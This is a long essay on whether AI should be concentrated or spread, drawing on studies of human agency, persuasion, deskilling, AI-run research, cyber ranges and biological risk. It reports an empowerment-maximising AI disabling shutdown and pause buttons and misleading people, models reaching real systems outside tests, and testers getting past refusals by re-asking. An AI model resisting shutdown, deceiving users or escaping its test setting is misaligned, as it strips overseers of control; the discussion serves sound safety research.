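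Researchers could estimate how much an AI's recommendation influences people's choices by showing it to a randomly chosen group and hiding it from the rest. If 90% of the first group chose the recommended option and only 30% of the second did, the recommendation would have a large influence. This would not prove manipulation, because good medical advice also changes people's choices. To help tell the two apart, researchers could test whether people kept to their choice after hearing the best case against it from someone with nothing to gain.

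These measures are also risky to use as an AI's goal. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI trained to maximise their measure would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable a pause button as well. It might also mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. The score could then be high even though people were misinformed and unable to switch the AI off.

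### Tests of collective agency

Individual scores can also miss the power that people have together. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a proposal. If 1,000 of them are each independently equally likely to vote either way, the remaining voter decides the result only when the others split evenly, which happens about 2.5% of the time. That voter's empowerment over the result is less than a thousandth of a bit, yet the voters as a group decide it completely. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several that interact. Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest scoring groups by the goals they could reach together, but only sketch the idea in a footnote.

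Until someone develops such a measure, researchers can watch what happens when people try to use their power. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that delegation reduces people's influence when practical ways to contest or replace the AI disappear. That points to five tests. Take a country that uses AI to decide who receives welfare benefits:

| Test | What researchers could observe |
|---|---|
| Can people refuse? | A town votes not to use the AI. Does it keep its funding, and do its residents still receive their payments? |
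| Can they reverse the decision? | Officials switch the AI off for a week. How quickly can trained staff take over? |
| Can they leave? | A claimant asks for a human assessor or another provider. How long does the change take, and what does it cost? |
| Can they replace whoever is in charge? | Voters elect a new government. Does the AI follow its instructions, including ones that reduce the AI's own role? |
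| Do objections change decisions? | Many people object to a rule. How often does the rule change, compared with similar rules that drew no objections? |

Researchers need to observe people using these rights, because rights that exist only on paper may fail when people need them. If nobody has ever switched the AI off, people may be content, or they may have learned that trying is useless. Regular drills would help researchers tell which is true.

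A controller could also pass by yielding on small matters and refusing on large ones, so the tests should include decisions about the controller's own power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as a way for people to control a government by threatening to remove it, but adds that those in power can also restrict people, for example by limiting free speech. Winning an election is therefore weak evidence of collective agency if the AI's controller decides what voters hear.

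Not every objection should succeed, since objections often conflict. Decisions should depend on how many people object and how good their reasons are. Researchers should also report results separately for poor people and minorities, because a system could score well on average by changing decisions whenever rich people objected.

### A study that could test the competing views

A direct test of the dispute would vary how concentrated AI is and measure human agency in each case. Existing experiments on the number of AIs have measured other things. On user welfare, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds that several AIs, each misaligned in a different way, can serve a user almost as well as an aligned one, provided that some mixture of their interests comes close to the user's. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than one agent attacked in 78.5% of the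 wars in its multipolar games, compared with 51.9% in its two-agent games. Part of that difference arises because larger groups contain more possible attackers, and the figures do not measure human agency.

A better study might recruit 3,000 people and divide them into 100 simulated towns of 30. For several weeks, AI would run each town's budget, services and news. Researchers would randomly give each town one controller or five, and separately decide whether residents had the right to overrule the AI. All the towns would have the same total computing power and equally capable models, because otherwise researchers might confuse the effect of concentration with that of better AI. Some of the towns with five controllers would use copies of one model and others would use different models. A few more towns would have no AI, for comparison.

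Halfway through the experiment, the researchers would secretly tell the controllers to pursue a policy that residents opposed. The researchers would then apply the five tests, measure each resident's power, and record welfare separately. Because they would assign controllers to whole towns, they would have 100 independent cases, not 3,000.

The table shows how often objections might change a decision under four possible results. The numbers are invented.

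| Result would favour | One controller, no right to overrule | One controller, right to overrule | Five controllers, no right to overrule | Five controllers, right to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting agency before the number of controllers | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Opposing centralisation | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Having a single controller | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Having both rights and rivals | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

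In the last case, rights would work only if residents could turn to a rival controller for help. Both the agency camp and the opponents of centralisation would then be partly right.

People who want very few dominant systems care mainly about catastrophe, so the study should also let each controller take shortcuts that could bankrupt the whole town. Their view would gain support if towns with one controller went bankrupt less often and their residents kept as much agency as residents of other towns. If one controller prevented bankruptcies but left residents powerless, the study would show how much safety people gained in exchange for their agency, but they would still have to decide whether the trade was worthwhile.

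Even a clear result from a simulated town might not hold for far more capable AI, because volunteers can leave the simulation and the AI in it cannot seize an army. Governments could supplement the simulation with evidence from real services. When they introduce AI in stages, they could randomly choose which regions use one supplier and which use several, then run the same tests in both groups for years.

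Supporters of a handover would want to know whether people preferred AI rule after experiencing it. At the end, residents could vote on whether to let the AI decide everything, then vote again a month later on whether to take back control. If most residents chose AI rule both times, their lives improved, and the AI obeyed the towns that voted to remove it, that would be real evidence for a limited and reversible handover. It would be much weaker evidence for a permanent one, because the residents would have known they could change their minds.

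## What the evidence on human agency shows so far

The studies that come closest to measuring human agency are much narrower than an experiment on whole towns would be. Most involve one person talking to one AI, and few concern what people can do together. None compares people served by a single AI provider with people served by several, so they provide only indirect evidence about the dispute over concentration.

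### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, analyses 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI might wrongly convince them that the forest is scrubland, push them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

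This approach is almost the reverse of the formal measures, which count options. It counts a prisoner as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, but not a millionaire deceived by a chatbot.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated the danger in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level. That is a lenient standard, since two ratings picked at random from the four levels would be that close 62.5% of the time.

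Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would still include 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

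These figures describe what a conversation might do to someone. Signs of actual effects were rarer. Users appeared to adopt a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to act against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Those who had taken up a conspiracy theory mostly expressed no regret. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who follows bad advice may never tell the chatbot.

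The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, especially from about June 2025. The rise also occurred within riskier topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain it, but the kinds of people who rate conversations may have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that trained its AI only to win approval could make the problem worse.

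This evidence covers only individual agency among users of one company's product. The most important unknown for concentration is whether people checked Claude's advice with a friend or another AI before acting on it. The researchers could not tell, because they saw each conversation in isolation.

### How assistants from different companies behave

*HumanAgencyBench* tested 25 models from five developers instead of one, using 3,000 requests written by an AI model, 500 for each of six behaviours. A different AI model marked the answers, deducting points for particular faults. An assistant did well if it asked for missing information, respected unusual values, corrected false claims, left important decisions to the user, helped students think instead of handing them the answer, and declined to act as a partner or personal adviser. Average scores for the six behaviours ranged from 24% to 42%.

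No developer's models scored highest on every test. When users asked an assistant to make a major life decision for them, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% for leaving the decision to the user, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. But Anthropic's models had the lowest score, 25.1%, when a user had an eccentric priority, such as a love of palindromes, and was willing to give up something like money for it. Meta's models scored 56.2% on the same test.

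Scores also changed greatly between versions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for keeping social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A change like that would affect everybody at once if they all used one provider, whereas people who disliked it could switch providers if there were several. But users in the Claude study tended to approve of the conversations that put their agency at risk, so some might switch to an assistant that served them worse.

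The benchmark measures how assistants behave, not what happens to the people who use them. Its requests are artificial, each test ends after a single reply, and newer models have replaced those it covers. The marking also depends on debatable judgements, since a person in a hurry may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. When 468 people marked a sample of the answers, a typical marker's agreement with the others was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI marker's agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58.

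### Persuasion in surveys and in daily life

An AI that could change people's minds at will would threaten their individual agency and their ability to govern themselves. Two experiments from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how close AI is to having this ability.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. AI raised agreement by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, even though the debaters had picked the issues, prepared for weeks and stood to win up to £1,000. Debaters who then practised against the AI reached 9.7 points, which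 was not a statistically significant improvement.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People had little sense of when a persuader was making things up, so they could not discount the false claims.

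Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conversations that nobody had arranged. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

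Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, those effects would be roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities, 40% of the targeted users never saw basic income mentioned. The opinions of those who did shifted only slightly more than average, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

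The two results are consistent. AI is very persuasive once people agree to a long discussion, but they rarely have one in ordinary use. AI's effect had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of their participants again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez and colleagues found that the targeted users thought the chatbot was more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that manipulated its users could therefore lose them to a competitor, but a monopolist would run much less risk of losing them.

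The effect of hidden persuasion on an election also depends on the provider's market share. The study estimates that such persuasion moves roughly 1% of users' votes in one direction, although the margin of error includes zero. If the true effect is 1%, a provider that served every voter could reverse an election that would otherwise end 50.4% to 49.6%. If five providers each served a fifth of voters, one acting alone would shift only 0.2% of the total vote, too little to change the result, and a rival might push the other way. But if all five pushed in the same direction, voters would be no better protected than under a monopoly.

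Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides in a campaign had equal access to the best AI, its maker could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the AI would argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, so AI could either widen or narrow differences in power.

Neither study shows how much influence a determined company could have. The hidden persuader was guided only by written instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive. It also dealt with only one issue, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people already hold firm opinions.

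### Skills that fade

People can take back a task from AI only if they still know how to do it. Some of the clearest evidence that they may forget comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

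The doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. But the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the difference. The study also does not show whether the skill would return with practice.

People can lose a skill without losing agency. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss matters more when people need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes or manage without it, as doctors need to be able to spot growths unaided. If doctors across a health service lose that ability, the loss also affects collective agency, because a government that wanted to drop its AI supplier might find its doctors out of practice. A second supplier would help if one company failed or raised its prices, but it would not keep the doctors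 in practice.

### What workers want to keep

People may lose agency at work because their employers choose to automate, regardless of what workers prefer. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Stanford researchers led by Yijia Shao surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about their preferences on automating 844 tasks, and asked AI experts what the technology could do. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where AI does the whole task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the task requires continuous human involvement.

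Workers welcomed automation for 46.1% of the tasks, often because it would free them for more valuable work. In 45.2% of the occupations, workers most commonly preferred an equal partnership with AI. They also tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and conflict with employers seems most likely where the two groups differ.

The survey is useful because it treats delegation as something people may want. Someone who is glad to hand over filing expenses has lost no agency worth keeping. But the survey records what individuals want, not whose wishes prevail, and it doesn't cover whether one company or several supplied the AI.

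Employment figures don't fill that gap. Economists disagree about how much AI has reduced hiring, and even a clear answer would be indirect evidence, because a job gives a worker bargaining power only if the employer would struggle without them. Unemployment could stay low while people moved into jobs that employers kept out of habit or because the law required a human signature. Conversely, people who lost their jobs might keep a good deal of political influence if they could still vote and organise. A better study of collective agency at work would record whether strikes and negotiations still change employers' decisions in heavily automated firms.

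### AI research done by AI

AI companies are delegating more of their work to AI than almost anyone else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, divides this work into doing the research, reviewing it and making the decisions.

AI has gone furthest in doing AI research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the share of the company's research and development that it "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that when Claude was asked to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

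These numbers measure how much work AI does, not how much people still control. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024 but that the real gain in productivity was unclear. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, but a company could automate nearly all of its coding and still have people choose what to build.

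The figures on human review are more worrying. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, people see no more than about one in a million. If one record in 100,000 contained something dangerous, a person who read 50 at random would have a 0.05% chance of finding one. Human review can work at this scale only if the monitors choose the right 50, so human oversight depends on the judgement of other AIs. If those AIs have the same blind spots as the ones they monitor, the dangerous records may never reach a person.

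People have kept the most control over decisions. The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that companies are increasingly giving AI high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release, but the evidence in the body of the report is weaker. Pistillo and colleagues write that people still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential go-or-stop decisions. They cite early signs of change, including an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

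That authority could still mean little in practice. One company has acknowledged that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". An executive who can refuse to release a model may find it difficult to use that right well if they have only AI-written summaries of AI-run tests to go on.

Companies also have a strong reason to keep handing work to AI, because whatever people still do becomes the slowest part of the work. If AI instantly did the tasks that fill 80 days of a 100-day project, the project would still take 20 days, five times as fast as before. Handing over half of the remaining human work would cut it to 10 days, ten times as fast as the original. Each step brings a bigger gain in speed than the last, so companies would gain the most speed by removing the final human checks.

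Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies past those checks, which supports the argument that fewer rivals would be safer. But they point out that AI companies expect an early lead in automated research to last. If the companies are right, the race that weakens human control could also end with a single winner. The report does not include a company without competitors for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the delegation is due to rivalry and how much to the wish to save time.

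All this is direct evidence about a few companies' control over their own research. It bears on collective agency because what these companies build may affect everyone, but the public has little say in how they build it. Even the basic facts come from the companies, which publish them voluntarily and measure them in different ways.

### Oil wealth and the vote

No country yet runs mainly on AI, but some have long lived on income that depends on the labour or taxes of few of their citizens. Drago and Laine's comparison between AI and oil rests on whether governments with such income give their people less say, which historians and political scientists can therefore study.

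In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less cause to demand a say, and that it can also afford stronger security forces. He also suggested that oil can make a country rich without the education and skilled work that help people organise.

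Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that oil did not cause. A country with weak institutions, for example, may depend on oil because few other industries can grow there. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using some records dating back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

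Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil and kept a large part of the profit. Governments in many countries then took over the industry and began to collect far more of the money. Andersen and Ross reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only after that change.

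The dispute is not over, since other things also changed in the 1970s. But if Andersen and Ross are right, who controls the income matters as well as how much there is. This is the most direct historical evidence on concentration, although it bears on who controls AI rather than on how many AI systems there are. A government that owned the country's AI, or taxed one very large AI company, might come to resemble an oil state, while one that drew the same revenue from thousands of firms and millions of shareholders would have more people to bargain with.

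Timing also seems to matter. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil appears to do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies, which gives today's democracies some reason for hope. But the comparison may be too reassuring, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its army, police and ministries. Advanced AI might replace those people too, which has not happened in any country in these studies.

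## Whether spreading capability raises or lowers catastrophic risk

Someone whose main fear is mass death needs to know whether disaster becomes more or less likely as more people get access to powerful AI. Evidence about human agency will not sway them. Much of the newest evidence on catastrophic risk concerns open-weight models, which people can download. A company can monitor customers who use a model through its own service and cut them off, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

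### Breaking into a hardened network

The evidence is best for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the same attack.

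AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range follows many best practices for defending a network and has no deliberately planted weaknesses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

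The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no human defenders were watching the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that in a separate test on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite.

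A break-in also falls far short of a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step towards one needs its own evidence. The harm has to spread, continue despite attempts to stop it, and exceed people's ability to recover. Zero Energy is strong evidence that AI can take the first step cheaply, but it provides little evidence about whether a country could restore its power grid afterwards.

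### From a guarded model to a download

Developers can put safeguards on a closed model. OpenAI's *path to astra* states that, in the company's tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt's outcome were independent, an attacker who could retry freely would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The company's power to ban accounts therefore matters as much as the refusals.

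Neither barrier offers much protection once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't ban people who run it on their own computers. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

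In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a more capable open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matches Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, but anyone can download Kimi. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that, on one small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which is better, but Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost only about $42.

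Neither model broke into Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open models continue to trail by the four to seven months that AISI has measured, one with similar skills would arrive between about March and June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

Attackers already use weaker models. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen this rise since September. Attackers combine software designed to test a network's defences with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. Because access can be resold, keeping weights private does not keep every attacker out, but it gives the developer a chance to find and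 close the accounts they use.

### Biology is harder to patch

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Nobody can ethically test whether an AI helps people make one, so researchers test the component skills instead. AISI found in 2025 that models outperformed experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. AISI's findings also indicate that AI is bringing dangerous lab work within reach of novices, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although this has become harder over time.

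Good advice makes starting a pandemic easier, but it would still be difficult because it requires materials, equipment and practical skill. These results therefore raise the estimated danger, but it is unclear by how much.

Many specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, are already public. According to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best-performing tools have high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools is therefore both fully open source and has high misuse potential. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards.

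Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight protein models without harming their other abilities, but that further training might reverse the effect. Keeping a tool private would also achieve little if an AI agent could rebuild it from the paper that describes it, and AISI has begun to test whether agents can do this.

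The argument for restricting access is stronger in biology than in computing because defence is slower. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the correction to all its customers within hours. A new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and people then have to agree to take it. Someone could therefore reasonably support open models that are good at hacking but oppose ones that are good at designing viruses.

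### Defenders with the same models

An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes his figures: large technology companies were correcting hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month.

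The delay before open models catch up gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can find them with a free model. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every two months, a ten-month delay would leave about 3% of them unfixed, and a four-month delay would leave 25%. The repair rate is invented, but the delay has shortened. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in July 2026.

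Defenders also find AI harder to use than attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI gets no such clear feedback, and it works on live systems where a bad fix could shut down the company it was meant to protect, so somebody has to check each important change. When Chismon wrote this in September, software makers were already issuing fixes at record rates, and attacks had not risen to match. The NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks two months later.

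Machine-checked proofs could give defenders a more lasting advantage. Testing can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. In a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies every step of the argument that a program will never do something forbidden, whatever input it receives. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that their proof for the operating-system core seL4, some 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write many such proofs, so software makers may be able to protect far more programs this way.

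A proof about a program's code covers only the properties someone thought to state, and even a program without flaws will let in an intruder who has the right password. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic methods that such proofs would not have prevented, like trying login details that someone had left exposed.

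All this defensive work requires defenders, but not everyone, to have good AI. A developer could give the maintainers of important software access several months before anyone else. But open models have some advantages for defence. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending private data to an outside company, and the price can be much lower. AISI estimated the cost of one long test run at $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A charity or town council might be able to afford only the cheapest.

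### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than try to confine powerful AI to a few organisations. They think confinement would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling, and that it would reduce competition and create single points of failure.

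They add that a model often cannot detect whether a request is harmful, because the text of a persuasive email may not reveal whether it is an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password. The best place to stop the theft is therefore after the email is sent, in email filters, web browsers and banks. These defences work whichever model wrote the message, even if its developer ignored every rule.

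The NCSC's experience supports them. None of the recent attacks relied on a new weakness, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes British organisations' exposure to years of "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Restricting AI would not repair those systems, and human hackers could exploit them too.

But the attackers the NCSC describes used much weaker models than GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy already followed many of the recommended practices, and Astra still got in every time. Resilience also depends on institutions learning from small attacks before large ones arrive. Nielsen expects this learning to fail if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. With an engineered pandemic, there might be no smaller attack to learn from first.

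The two approaches can work together. A restriction that fails after six months still gives people six months to repair their systems, if they use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against relying on restriction indefinitely than against delaying the spread of the few abilities that could cause irreversible harm.

### What 272 experts feared

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* allows a rough comparison of the different camps' fears. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each risk in their area would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as usual, and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

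| Risk | Carrying on as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Racing between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The experts ranked misuse through weapons and cyberattacks first and power centralisation second, but the estimates are too uncertain for the order to mean much. The margins of error overlap, running from 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12% to 25% for power centralisation. When the experts picked their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included power centralisation, more than chose any other risk. So the experts did not consider either camp's main fear negligible.

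The experts estimated that precautions would cut the risk from racing by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations building AI are often those best placed to profit from it. If the experts are right, ordinary regulation could remove much of the danger of racing without reducing the field to one developer. This is only a weak argument against monopoly, since the study did not specify the precautions and the experts may have imagined very different ones.

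The percentages probably look more alarming than they should. An event counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, killed more than a million people or led to a lasting global tyranny. "Power centralisation" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments that set a far higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

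The study also did not cover how each risk would change with more or fewer developers. An expert could consider misuse the greatest danger and still think a monopoly would make matters worse.

### A toy model of the tradeoff

A simple formula can represent that missing relationship. It is an illustration with invented inputs, not a forecast. Suppose that n equally capable actors control advanced AI, and that each has a chance p of committing a disastrous act that nobody can stop. As with the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose also that a lone actor has a chance g of seizing lasting power over everyone else, and that rivals reduce this chance to g/n by restraining one another. Then

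total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n + g/n.

Adding the two terms slightly overstates the total because both disasters could happen. With g at 20%, not far from the 23% estimate that a handful of people will end up in control, the formula gives these results:

| Actors | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 21.0% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 14 | 52.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |
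| 50 | 92.7% | 39.9% | 5.3% |

The total is lowest with about 2 actors if p is 5%, with 4 or 5 if it is 1%, and with 14 or 15 if it is 0.1%. When p is small, one more actor adds roughly p to the first danger and removes roughly g/n² from the second. The two effects balance when

n = √(g/p).

Two people can therefore accept the same formula and disagree widely about how many actors there should be. Someone who thinks any careless developer could start a pandemic will choose a high p and want very few actors, while someone who expects defenders to stop nearly everything will choose a low p and want many. Their views on g matter too, since quadrupling g doubles the best number of actors.

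Reasonable changes to the formula matter less than changes to the inputs. If rivals reduced the risk of a power grab to g/n² instead of g/n, the best numbers of actors would be about 2, 3 or 4, and 7. Preventing a power grab would take fewer actors, but whether the best number was two or several would still depend on p. Only someone who denied that rivals restrain one another would need a fundamentally different formula.

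Correlation between actors could undo the benefit of having many of them. If 14 actors relied on copies of one flawed model, and the flaw also prevented them from resisting a power grab, they would behave like a single actor. With p at 0.1%, the total risk would be 20.1% instead of 2.8%.

Gaps in capability could make things even worse. If there were one leader and 13 followers, and the followers were strong enough to cause a disaster but too weak to restrain the leader, the first term would be about 1.4% and the second would stay at 20%. The total would be 21.4%, slightly more than under a monopoly. Open-weight models could produce this result if they spread the ability to do harm but were always released too late to balance the leading developer.

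Spreading capability could also give an enormous number of people access to a dangerous model. If a million people could use one, keeping the chance of disaster at 1% would require their average chance of causing it to be no more than about one in 100 million. Most people don't want to cause a disaster, so the average may well be that low for a model that can only break into company networks, but it may not be for one that can guide a novice through making a virus.

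The formula leaves out human agency. A world in which 14 AI companies slowly took every important decision away from people would score well if nobody seized power and no other catastrophe occurred. A third term could account for this loss, but if the loss were equally likely with any number of actors, the term would raise every total equally and leave the best number of actors unchanged. People who consider the number of systems secondary believe something close to this, but the formula can't show whether they are right.

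### Measuring p and g

Measuring p by observation alone would be very slow. If p is a yearly risk, statisticians would need about 3,000 disaster-free years, added up across all the actors, to be fairly confident that it was below 0.1%. Five developers would take 600 years to accumulate that many, and their technology would have changed long before then.

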